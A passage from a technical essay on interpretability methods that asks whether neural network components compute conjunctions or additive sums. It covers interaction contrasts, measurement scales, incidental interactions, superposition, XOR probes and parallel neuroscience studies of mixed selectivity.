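They then build a layer with fewer neurons, in which each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs, again with a bias of −1, and fires when at least two of them are present. The average of all the neurons connected to both medication and child approximates the AND of that pair if few inputs are active at once. A neuron in this layer could pass a factorial test for medication and child and also fire for several other pairs.

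Trained networks can arrive at similar solutions. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) examines small networks trained on logical formulas and finds consistently negative biases where the formula is an OR of several ANDs. These biases are usually closer to zero than the textbook formula for AND requires. With a bias of −0.7 instead of −1, for example, the outputs would be 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.3, so the AND would also respond weakly to either input alone.

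Such a neuron arguably just adds. No term in its pre-activation depends on both properties together, and a strong enough signal for one can make up for the absence of the other. An adult who lists six drugs might produce a medication signal of 4 instead of 2, which gives a pre-activation of 1.5 and the same output as a child's question. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses "additive" in this sense. Its toy example decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a bias subtracts 1.5. The score is positive only for multiples of 6, which is an AND, but the paper calls the mechanism additive because each circuit contributes separately.

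One argument for calling a thresholded sum a conjunction is that later layers receive its output, not the pre-activation, and the output is the same for a message with only one of the properties as for a message with neither. Also, if thresholded sums didn't count, almost no ReLU neuron could be said to compute an AND, because a pre-activation is always a sum of inputs.

The pre-activation also helps show where the interaction is computed. Because it is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, its IC is the same weighted sum of their ICs. If the pre-activation already has a positive IC, something earlier in the network produced the interaction (possibly only a normalisation layer), and the neuron is passing it on. If the pre-activation is additive and the output is conjunctive, the neuron itself combined the signals. A neuron that computes an AND from separate signals should therefore have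 an additive pre-activation.

Saying that a feature computes a conjunction rather than a sum is therefore incomplete unless we say where we measured it. The neuron in the table is conjunctive in its output but additive in its pre-activation. The additive pre-activation matters because, as the drug-list example shows, it predicts false alarms that the four output means do not reveal.

Gated neurons multiply two signals, so they have no single pre-activation. Suppose one signal is 1 without medication and 4 with it, and the other is 1 for an adult and 4 for a child. The outputs are then 1, 4, 4 and 16, as in the first table, and taking logarithms makes the two effects additive. If each signal is instead zero without its property, the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 16. In that case no amount of medication vocabulary can make the neuron fire for an adult, whereas a strong enough medication signal could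 push a thresholded sum over its threshold.

### Logits, probabilities and changes of sign

Researchers often measure the model's output instead of a component inside it. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function converts these logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With two options, the probability of one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is its logit minus the other's. This curve is steepest at z = 0 and nearly flat at both ends.

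Suppose a model either adds "ask a parent or a doctor" to its answer or leaves it out, and that medication and a child each raise z by 2. The effects are additive in logits, but their interaction in probability depends on the starting point:

| z with neither | Probability: neither, either one, both | IC of z | IC of probability | IC of log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 | 0 | +0.24 | −0.74 |
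| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| −1 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.74 |

A slightly more cautious system prompt could move the model from the first line to the last. A researcher who measured only probabilities would then report that the interaction had changed from positive to negative, even though each property still had the same effect on z.

An interaction can also be present on both scales but have opposite signs. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate 10,000 employees, some of whom take part in a mentoring programme meant to stop them quitting. The programme lowers the probability of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. In percentage points, the reduction is larger on site (13.9 against 3.4). In logits, it is larger among remote workers, and the interaction coefficient is +0.87. A company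 that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should mentor the on-site workers, because the programme prevents more resignations per person there. Rohrer and Arslan suggest that the logit comparison may be the better guide if the company expects the unusually high quitting rate on site to be temporary.

Academic fields favour different scales. Psychologists tend to interpret the logit coefficient, while Rohrer and Arslan quote an editorial in a leading sociology journal declaring that "the case is closed" against doing so. Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that there is a single proper scale, because each level of description, from behaviour down to neurotransmitters, has its own scale.

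In a language model, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A nearly linear map turns this total into logits, so a logit can be split into contributions from individual components. Chughtai and colleagues did this for prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads raised the logits of answers related to the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome, whatever the prompt asked for. Others raised the logits of many countries, whatever the subject. Both groups raised the logit of Italy. Their contributions add in the logits, but the choice of the top answer can still behave like an AND. In the toy example of divisibility by 6, the IC is 0 for the score, about 0.05 for the probability and 1 for the decision. If the model multiplied all its scores by ten, the IC of the probability would rise to 0.98,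 while that of the score would stay at 0.

### Choosing the scale before seeing the data

The choice should follow from the hypothesis:

| Scale | Hypothesis it suits |
|---|---|
| Pre-activation | The inputs to this neuron already contain an interaction |
| Activation | This neuron sends later layers a conjunctive signal |
| Sparse autoencoder activation | This learned feature works as a detector of the pair |
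| Logit, or difference between two logits | Contributions to the output add up |
| Log probability | One property changes by what factor the other multiplies the probability of a word |
| Probability | The two properties together change how often the model does something |

The first layer of a sparse autoencoder, the encoder, typically ends in a ReLU, so it can produce the ReLU row of the earlier table by itself. But the encoder is not part of the language model, whose later layers read the original activation vector. If the encoder's weighted sum is additive and only the feature activation is conjunctive, the autoencoder's threshold created the AND. This may not matter to someone who wants to use the feature as a monitor, but it undermines the claim that the model computed the conjunction. Researchers should therefore report the weighted sum as well as the feature activation.

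A word's log probability, which reading researchers negate and call surprisal, equals its logit minus a term that depends on every token's logit. A property can therefore lower a word's log probability just by raising other tokens' logits. The term cancels in the difference between two words' log probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits.

A researcher who chooses among six possible scales after seeing the data could pick the one that gives the preferred answer, so the researcher should choose the main scale in advance and give a reason. Making the effects additive isn't a good reason. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) gives the example of a cube root that removes an interaction but makes little sense unless the original measurement is a volume.

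Reporting results on a second scale takes little extra work and is often informative. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends logits as the default for cell survival, which lies between 0 and 1, and two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. The natural scales are the output and the pre-activation for a neuron, and the probability and the logit difference for the model's behaviour. If the two scales give different answers, the researcher should publish the contrast and the four cell means on each, so readers can see whether a floor, a ceiling or a curve in between accounts for the difference.

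## Do networks show interactions even when no conjunction is needed?

Even on a scale chosen in advance, an F test compares the interaction contrast with zero. This comparison is appropriate only if a component that doesn't combine two properties has an interaction contrast of exactly zero, which is rarely true in a neural network. A network repeatedly adds, thresholds and rescales the same numbers, so two unrelated properties usually change each other's signals a little. An interaction is incidental if a nonlinear network shows it even though the network's task doesn't require combining the two factors. With enough test messages, even a tiny incidental interaction becomes statistically significant.

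### Networks trained on an additive language

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Everyone Was Right*. They wanted to know whether a language model represents "walk" as a verb just by combining "walk" with "verb", or whether it also represents something specific to that combination. This is hard to check in real language, so they first built artificial languages. Each had 60 words, four grammatical classes and 400 contexts, and each word occurred 24 times in each class, always in a different context. A small network was trained to predict the probabilities of the next token. The researchers set these probabilities by adding as many as four terms in the logits, one each for the word, the class, the context, and the particular combination of word and class. Without the last term, the language is purely additive.

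The networks had one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units, which were either ReLUs or simple linear units. Varying the languages, the networks and the random seeds gave 37,800 training runs. For each word i and class c, Houghton and colleagues averaged the hidden activation vectors over contexts and split the average into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

This is the same ANOVA equation, with 60 words and four classes instead of two levels per factor. The vector α(i) is what word i has in common across classes, β(c) is what class c has in common across words, and γ(i, c) is the remainder. The paper reports the interaction share of these vectors.

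Because γ is a remainder, it also includes noise. If the estimate of γ is off by a random error e, its squared length is too large by |e|² on average, so the interaction share would be positive even in an additive network. To avoid this, the researchers split the observations of each word and class into two halves, estimated γ from each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the error terms in the dot product average to zero, leaving the true squared length. In simulations with known answers, the median estimate was 0.101 when the true share was 0.100. When the true share was zero, the method falsely detected an interaction in about 5% of runs, the intended false alarm rate.

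Where the language was purely additive, the ReLU networks still had a small interaction. Its median share was 0.0056 in the widest networks, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 45% of runs. The evidence for the interaction is that this rate is about nine times what would be expected with no interaction. A share of 0.0056 in one network would mean little, since some simulations with no interaction gave larger values. The linear networks can't produce such an interaction at any width, because a linear function of a sum is also a sum. In a ReLU network, only the outputs have to be right, so the hidden units can respond nonlinearly to their summed inputs as long as the output layer roughly cancels the nonlinearity.

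### The same measurement in pretrained models

Houghton and colleagues then applied the decomposition to six pretrained language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects, in sentences from existing collections. At the embedding layer, before the model has used any context, the interaction share was between 0.0009 and 0.0088. By the last layer, it was between 0.096 and 0.245 for nouns and verbs, and between 0.045 and 0.094 for subjects and objects. These shares aren't comparable to the one-third share for an ideal two-by-two AND, because differences among dozens of words make up most of the variation here.

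The interaction also contains usable information. The researchers removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to tell each word's noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model of each family, the probes were right 90% and 94% of the time. For subjects and objects they were right 80% and 84% of the time, and with shuffled labels they were right about half the time. The words before the target explain little of the interaction, since a linear prediction from the preceding token's activations accounted for 8% to 21% of it in the last layer.

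Not all of this interaction is incidental. "A book" and "to book" have different continuations, and the difference isn't the same as between "a walk" and "to walk", so treating the combinations separately can help a model predict text. The results from artificial languages suggest that some interaction would appear even if it didn't help prediction, but they don't show how much of the 0.245 it accounts for. Running the same sentences through untrained copies of the models would help estimate that.

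### A random network in which nearly every unit has an interaction

In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, Enel, Procyk and colleagues (2016) studied a reservoir network, in which the units have fixed random connections to one another and training changes only the connections to the outputs. Their network had 1,000 units and learned a task designed for monkeys, in which the animal searches four targets for the one that gives juice and then repeats that choice several times. In each of 30 simulations, they ran an ANOVA on every unit, with the chosen target and the task phase (searching or repeating) among the factors.

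Nobody had designed or trained the 1,000 units to combine target and phase, but on average 99.9% of them had a significant interaction between the two. Neuroscientists call such interactions nonlinear mixed selectivity. With noise in the inputs, the number of units with an interaction fell to 742, compared with 28 of 85 neurons recorded from monkeys doing the task.

Units with a useful conjunctive response were much rarer. The first reward in each search is the animal's cue to stop searching, so a unit that detects it would respond to a reward during the search phase, but not to an unrewarded choice or a later reward. Only about 1.1% of the units responded significantly more to the first reward than to both unrewarded choices and later rewards, and Enel and colleagues concluded that this was no more than expected by chance. Yet an output unit trained to detect the first reward succeeded in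 all 30 simulations. The information was spread across many units, none of which had to be a detector. A researcher who tested only for significant interactions would have classified almost every unit as conjunctive.

### Normalisation makes features share a fixed length

One common source of incidental interactions is normalisation. Before a block in a transformer reads the residual stream, the model usually rescales the vector to a standard length. Suppose that the vector for a message has a background part of length 4, that medication adds a part of length 3, and that a child asker adds another part of length 3, all at right angles to one another. The lengths before rescaling are then 4 with neither property, √(16 + 9) = 5 with either one, and √(16 + 9 + 9) = 5.83 with both. Dividing each vector by its length gives:

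| Part of the rescaled vector | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| Child | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| Medication plus child | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
| Background | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 | +0.09 |

The original vectors were perfectly additive, but after rescaling, the combined readout is 1.03 instead of 1.2. Even a component that reads only the medication part now has an interaction with the asker's age. The sign depends on the component, since one that reads the background has a positive contrast. The interaction accounts for only 0.8% of the variation among the four rescaled vectors.

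The effect also depends on how strong the two signals are compared with the rest of the message. The combined readout would be only 0.5% below the additive prediction with a background of length 30, compared with 14% for a background of length 4. If the background grows with sentence length, short test sentences could therefore have larger incidental interactions than long ones.

Attention is similarly constrained because each head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens. If a head attends to both "ibuprofen" and "I'm nine", each one gets less attention than it would without the other.

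### Saturation and other curves

A second source of interactions is saturation, where a unit's output flattens as its input grows. The units in the reservoir network use the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. Like the curve from logits to probabilities, tanh can turn additive inputs into a positive or negative interaction, depending on where on the curve they start.

The same thing happens with any smooth curve f. If the properties add small amounts a and b to an input z, then

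IC ≈ f″(z) · a · b

where f″ is the curvature of f, the rate at which its slope changes. The contrast is zero only where the curve is straight, and that explains why nearly every unit in a network of tanh units can have an interaction. The formula also explains why many incidental interactions are small. Halving both a and b roughly halves the main effects, which are proportional to a or b alone, but it divides the interaction by four. A ReLU is straight except at its corner, so it produces an interaction only when the properties take the input across zero, as in a thresholded sum.

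### Random weights compute many ANDs at once

The third source is computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more functions than it has neurons by spreading each function over many shared neurons. Hänni and colleagues study it through the universal-AND problem, where one layer must make the AND of every pair of its inputs (4,950 pairs for 100 inputs) available to a linear readout. They prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already does this if only a few inputs are active at a time.

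A simplified case shows how. Suppose that a ReLU layer has no biases and that its weights for medication and for a child are each +1 or −1 at random. There are then four kinds of neuron:

| Weights for medication and child | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁: +1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| N₂: +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| N₃: −1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
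| N₄: −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½(N₁ + N₄ − N₂ − N₃) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| N₂ + N₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

None of the four neurons has a conjunctive pattern, but adding those whose two weights have the same sign and subtracting the others gives a perfect AND. When only one property is present, the sign of the other weight makes no difference, so the two groups cancel. When both are present, only weights of the same sign reinforce each other. Other inputs disturb each neuron, but the readout averages over many neurons, so the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. The same random weights work for all the other pairs of properties, with a different readout for each.

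So a researcher could find a direction for "child asking about medication" in a layer that never learned anything about children or medication, as long as its inputs carried both signals. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses a concept, and they extend the warning to sparse autoencoder features.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) studied what a network learns when training does require all the ANDs. With 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons, each neuron's weights converged to two values, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Every neuron contributed to every AND, through the same sums and differences as in the table. Freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar readout, and learning those weights instead improved the loss only by a constant factor.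 When ten or more inputs were active at once, training began to find worse solutions. In one of them, the network output about 0.4 times the sum of each pair instead of computing the ANDs.

Trained layers aren't always so close to random ones. The small networks in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* learned to route the inputs of each AND to the same group of neurons, and such groups were much more common than in random weights. This is a good reason to compare a trained network with an untrained one. If a structure is more common in the trained network, training probably produced it.

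Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs separately, a task with no conjunctions. An earlier version of this experiment had seemed to show computation in superposition, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the network's success to a connection that bypassed the neurons. Without that connection, and with the usual squared-error loss, the network computed half of the functions perfectly and did not compute the rest. With a loss based on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, it approximated all 100. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs.

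Sharing neurons in this way creates interactions between inputs that the task does not require the network to combine. If one input is 1 and another is −1, they cancel in any neuron that gives them equal weight, and the neuron no longer responds to the first input.

But counting neurons can't establish the mechanism. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms are possible when a layer has far fewer neurons than there are features, and that learned solutions to the universal-AND problem may differ from the theoretical ones.

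### The puzzle of linearly readable XORs

In 2024, Sam Marks reported an experiment on the language model LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were short statements about cities, half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and some of them were negated. A linear probe could pick out the statements that had exactly one of the two properties "begins with Alice" and "is negated". The model has no obvious use for this XOR, but Marks found near-perfect probes for every XOR tested.

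The result is surprising because XOR can't be read linearly from two additive signals. If each property only adds its own direction, the four kinds of statement form a parallelogram, and no straight cut separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

In factorial terms, an XOR probe tests for an interaction. In the ANOVA equation, γ is multiplied by ab, which is +1 when both properties or neither are present and −1 when exactly one is. If the vector γ points even slightly out of the plane of the two main effects, a linear readout can recover the XOR. This is true in the normalisation example, where multiplying the background part by 3.28 and adding the medication and child parts gives 3.28 for neither or both and 3.22 for exactly one. Without noise, a probe could use that tiny gap to be right every time, so high accuracy doesn't imply a large interaction.

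Marks considered whether XORs turn up by chance in any large nonlinear network, but rejected this explanation after repeating the experiment with the model's weights shuffled. Marks thought it more likely that the model computes many useful conjunctions, such as "first name Michael and last name Jordan", and that a probe can add up the weak correlations between these and an arbitrary AND. Other researchers suggested that the model represents each property slightly differently when the other is present, for example because the two compete for attention. Hänni and colleagues suggested, based on their theorem, that random weights could explain the finding after all.

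There was also a practical worry that a probe trained only on adults' messages to detect medication might instead learn "medication XOR child", which would give the wrong answer for every child. Newgas suggests this should be uncommon, because probe training usually penalises large weights. In the learned universal-AND circuit, reading out the XOR takes weights of up to 13.3, while reading out a single property takes none above 4.

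Linear probes don't always recover a combination so well. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) compared them with probes that can also multiply two weighted sums of the activations. They measured AUROC, which is how reliably a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. On a task that depends on agreement between tokens, the multiplying probes scored 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher in Pythia models of several sizes. The task differed from Marks's, so this result doesn't show why LLaMA-2-13B had these XORs.

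### What to compare an interaction with

A better null hypothesis is that the interaction is no larger than interactions between properties the network does not need to combine. To test this, the researcher also has to measure some of those interactions.

Untrained networks are one source. The researcher runs the same messages through copies of the model with random initial weights. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) shows why this matters for probes. A probe could recover the remainder after division by 2, 4 or 8 from a model trained on base-8 numbers, but also from an untrained copy, because the last digit alone determines these remainders. The leading digit of a calculation's result, which depends on several input digits, was easier to recover from the trained model early in training.

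However, an untrained network can make the baseline too low. It may hardly distinguish children from adults, and if the two main effects are weak, the incidental interaction will be weaker still. The trained model therefore needs its own baseline. One option is to project its activations for the four kinds of message onto many random directions and compute the interaction contrast for each. Houghton and colleagues similarly used 200 random subspaces for comparison when they tested whether the interaction overlapped with the main effects. Most random directions also have weak main effects, so it is better to compare the suspected feature with directions, or other features, whose main effects are about as large as its own.

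A researcher can test the same component with pairs of unrelated factors. For the medication feature, this could mean crossing medication with British or American spelling, or with whether the message opens with a greeting. If medication interacts with spelling as strongly as with the asker's age, the feature probably isn't about children.

Suppose a large experiment estimates the additive medication feature's interaction contrast at 0.15, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.25. This contrast is statistically significant, but it is unremarkable if the contrasts for unrelated pairs range from −0.3 to 0.3. The conjunctive feature's contrast of 3.6 is 12 times the largest of these baselines. The first condition for a conjunctive pattern should therefore require the whole confidence interval to lie above the baseline range, rather than just a positive contrast.

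The researcher should also report the contrast as a fraction of the rise from the "neither" cell to the "both" cell. This fraction is 1 for an ideal AND and 0 for a sum. It is 92% (3.6 out of 3.9) for the conjunctive feature and about 4% for the additive feature.

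## How has neuroscience tested neurons for conjunctive coding?

Neuroscientists use ANOVA to test whether a single neuron combines two signals or just adds them. A neuron in a monkey's cortex that fires more for a stimulus on the left, and also more when a large reward is on offer, could be doing either. A neuron has pure selectivity if only one variable affects its firing rate, linear mixed selectivity if two variables have additive effects, and nonlinear mixed selectivity if the variables interact. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, note that the nonlinear group is broad. It includes both the "grandmother cell", which responds to only one combination of properties, and prefrontal neurons with seemingly random responses to mixtures of objects and tasks.

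### Why a linear readout needs interactions

The interest in nonlinear neurons comes from a theory about what other neurons can do with their signals. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of firing rates and compares it with a threshold. If all its inputs are additive, it can't compute the XOR of "medication" and "child", for the same reason that a linear probe can't read an XOR from two additive signals. One conjunctive neuron solves the problem:

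| | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication neuron (M) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Child neuron (C) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjunctive neuron (MC) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M + C − 2MC | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The medication and child neurons alone allow 14 of the 16 ways to sort four conditions into two groups. The conjunctive neuron adds the other two, XOR and its opposite. An OR neuron would work just as well, because twice its response minus M and C also gives the XOR pattern 0, 1, 1, 0. The theory therefore gives neuroscientists a reason to look for interactions of any shape, and most of their counts are not counts of conjunctive neurons.

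*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "mixed selectivity" to a 2013 analysis, led by Mattia Rigotti, of recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The monkeys saw two objects one after the other and had to remember the sequence, either to recognise it later or to reproduce it with eye movements. Four possible objects gave 12 ordered pairs, and using each pair in both tasks gave 24 conditions. If all neurons were additive, the average firing patterns for these conditions could vary along at most seven dimensions, one for the task and three for each position in the sequence. With interactions, they can vary along up to 23, and each extra dimension lets a linear readout sort the conditions in many more ways.

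Rigotti's group found high-dimensional patterns of neural activity on correct trials, and the dimensionality collapsed when the monkeys made errors. The researchers also removed individual neurons' selectivity for one aspect of the task, which is a main effect in factorial terms. They could still decode that aspect from the population because the interactions carried the information.

### Conflicting results

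Other recordings contained few interactions. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* (Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues, 2018) analysed recordings from a task in which two monkeys had to remember one of 24 locations and then look at it. Before or after the location, a picture showed them which of five amounts of juice they would get. Many of the 139 neurons in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex carried information about both location and reward. But the average F statistic for the interaction between location and reward was no higher during the trial than beforehand, when the monkey had seen neither cue. Most of the neurons that responded to both variables were adding them.

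*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared neurons in the prefrontal cortex with neurons in the parietal cortex, which is further back in the brain. A monkey saw a white square, waited three seconds and saw another. If the second square was in the same place, the monkey had to keep its eyes still. Otherwise, it had to look at the square. The two factors were the square's location and whether it appeared first or second. The interaction between them was significant in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%). The prefrontal share was still higher after the researchers matched the two samples for how many neurons responded to a single variable.

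However, at the 5% significance level used, chance alone would produce about 20 significant prefrontal neurons and 33 parietal ones. Only the prefrontal count exceeds chance, and only slightly. Interactions between location and reward occurred at close to the chance rate in both areas, consistent with Cavanagh and colleagues.

*Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023), however, did find an interaction between value and location. Monkeys chose between gambles on the left and right of a screen while the researchers recorded 929 neurons in five areas that respond to reward. The researchers fitted each neuron with a noise-only model, one in which value and side add, and one in which they interact. The interaction model predicted held-out data best for 10% to 19% of the neurons, depending on the area. To choose well in this task,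 the monkeys had to link each value to its side of the screen, whereas in the task of Cavanagh and colleagues, location alone determined the correct response. That might explain the disagreement, although the brain areas and analyses also differed.

*Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* (Zhou, Rosen and colleagues, 2021) used a task that can't be solved without an interaction. Monkeys saw two patterns of moving dots in turn and released a lever if both belonged to the same category, which is an XOR problem. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the second pattern's category on trials where the first pattern was from one category, then tested it on trials where the first was from the other. Its accuracy reached 77% with neurons from a parietal area but was no better than chance with prefrontal neurons.

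This suggests an interaction in the prefrontal cortex but doesn't establish one, because Taylor and Xu show that a classifier can fail to transfer even when effects add. Suppose a readout is 0 for an adult's message that isn't about medication and 2 for one that is, while the values for a child's messages are 1.5 and 3.5. Medication adds 2 in both cases, but a threshold of 1, chosen on adults' messages, would classify every child's message as a question about medication. Zhou and colleagues also directly measured how much the effect of the second category depended on the first, and this index was higher in the prefrontal neurons too.

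| Study | Variables | When a neuron counts as nonlinear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavanagh and colleagues | Location × reward | Interaction and both main effects, p < 0.05 | Interactions no stronger than before the trial |
| Dang and colleagues | Location × first or second square | Interaction, p < 0.05 | 8.7% prefrontal, 4.4% parietal |
| Johnston and colleagues | Value × side | Interaction model predicts best | 10% to 19% in each area |
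| Zhou and colleagues | First category × second category | Interaction and both main effects, p < 0.01 | More nonlinear in prefrontal than in parietal neurons |

### The rule of classification affects the count

These percentages aren't comparable, because the same neuron can be nonlinear under one rule and not under another. With enough trials to detect every effect, the rules give these results:

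| Response | Neither, A only, B only, both | Interaction required | Main effects required too | Conjunctive pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0, 1, 1, 2 | No | No | No |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product | 1, 4, 4, 16 | Yes | Yes | No |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes | No | No |

The rules classify XOR, the response that the matching task requires, differently. A neuron that fires whenever the two categories match has an interaction but no main effects. Zhou and colleagues class it as "nonmixed" because they wanted to separate neurons that still carried the two categories from neurons that carried only the decision. Under the rule of Dang and colleagues, the same neuron would be nonlinear.

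Requiring three significant effects also misses more of the neurons that qualify. An AND has two main effects and an interaction, all of equal size. If the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting each one, it will detect all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). This doesn't explain Cavanagh and colleagues' result, though, because very few of their neurons fit none of their categories, and the average interaction was at baseline whatever the rule.

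Vaccari and colleagues mention the "gain fields" of parietal neurons, whose visual response is multiplied by a factor that depends on where the eyes are pointing. The interaction between the visual stimulus and eye position therefore disappears on a log scale. Whether a neuron is described as coding a conjunction also depends on how researchers define the variables. Vaccari and colleagues note that a neuron tuned to a position is usually called selective for one variable, even though a position consists of two coordinates, while a neuron tuned to a position in a particular context is called mixed. Similarly, one researcher might describe a feature as detecting the single property "paediatric dosing", and another as detecting a conjunction of medication and child.

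### Interactions and mistakes

If animals use the interactions, these should be weaker when the animals make mistakes. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to turn left or right depending on the XOR of two cues. The paper reports that the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information per cell about the XOR on error trials than on correct ones. The mice took about as long on both, so they had probably not just stopped trying. In the matching task of Zhou and colleagues, the nonlinear prefrontal neurons responded differently on correct and incorrect match trials, while the responses of neurons that carried only the decision did not differ significantly.

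Dang and colleagues found no such effect. The average interaction F in their prefrontal neurons was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. As they point out, interactions were so rare in their data that a further drop would have been hard to see, and there were few error trials. Even the positive results are correlations, so a lapse of attention could explain them by both weakening the interaction and causing the mistake.

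### Setting the null by shuffling

The standard F test assumes that the noise is normally distributed and equally large in every condition. Firing rates often break both assumptions, because they can't fall below zero and usually vary more when they are high. The activations of sparse autoencoder features often break them too, because they are mostly zero. A permutation ANOVA instead uses the data to estimate how large F would be by chance. The researcher shuffles the condition labels, recalculates F, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which F is at least as large as in the unshuffled data.

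The null hypothesis depends on which labels the researcher shuffles. Shuffling all of them removes the main effects along with the interaction, so it tests whether the neuron responds to any of the labeled variables. Taylor and Xu used a more specific shuffle in their brain-imaging study. For each task, they subtracted the response to one category of object from the response to another, and then shuffled the task labels of these differences. If category and task have additive effects, the difference is the same in both tasks, so shuffling the labels changes nothing. For the medication feature, this means calculating the effect of medication twice for each item, once for the child and once for the adult, and swapping the two at random. A swap reverses the sign of the item's interaction contrast.

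Testing a neuron repeatedly over time requires a further correction, because a neuron that passes by chance at one moment is likely to pass at the next. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* applied such a correction to a three-by-five ANOVA for each neuron, in monkeys doing an attention task and a memory task at once. The usual method compares the longest run of significant moments with the longest runs in shuffled data. Tests on neighbouring tokens in a text have the same problem.

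The period before the cues gave Cavanagh and colleagues another useful baseline. In a language model that reads from left to right, the tokens before the first difference between an item's four versions can serve as a similar check. Their activations should be identical across the versions, so any interaction there comes from a mistake in the analysis.

### The dispute over sight and sound

Sensory researchers debated interactions long before the term "mixed selectivity" existed. In the 1980s, Alex Meredith and Barry Stein recorded from the cat superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head towards events. Some neurons fired far more spikes to a flash and a sound together than the sum of their responses to each alone. Many researchers came to treat this superadditive firing as the sign of multisensory integration.

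Later recordings from the same structure made superadditivity look less typical. In 2005 Terrence Stanford, Stephan Quessy and Stein varied the strength of the stimuli and found that additive responses were common, while superadditive ones occurred mainly with weak stimuli. A neuron that adds its inputs and responds by the amount the total exceeds a threshold would show the same pattern. With a threshold of 2.5, two inputs of 2 each produce no response alone and a response of 1.5 together. Two inputs of 10 each produce 7.5 alone and 17.5 together, which is 17% more than the sum of the separate responses.

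Meanwhile, brain-imaging researchers had adopted superadditivity as a test of whether a region combines the senses. In 2005, Michael Beauchamp and, separately, Paul Laurienti and colleagues argued that the test was too strict for imaging. Imaging averages over many neurons, so a few superadditive ones can go undetected, and the signal may level off when activity is high. One alternative required only that the response to both senses together exceed the larger of the two single-sense responses.

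The argument for the strict test is that a brain region could pass the weaker one without combining anything. If half its neurons respond only to sight and half only to sound, the region responds more to both together than to either alone, although no neuron receives both signals. The disagreement is partly about what "integration" means. A neuron that adds sight and sound integrates them in the sense that it receives both. But someone who labels a feature "A and B together" is claiming more than that, and the strict test is the right one for this claim, though passing it isn't sufficient.

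The multisensory test also had a flaw that is easy to repeat. Researchers often compared the response to both stimuli with the sum of the single responses and left out the "neither" cell. Suppose that any stimulus raises activity by 3 because it alerts the animal, and that sight and sound each add 2. The single responses are then 5 and 5, and the combined response is 7 instead of 10, even though the effects of sight and sound are additive. Using silence and darkness as the fourth cell doesn't help, because nothing alerts the animal and 7 − 5 − 5 + 0 is still −3. The "neither" trial should include another stimulus that alerts the animal, such as a touch. For the same reason, the "neither" version of a test message should be an adult's question about a magnet rather than an empty message.

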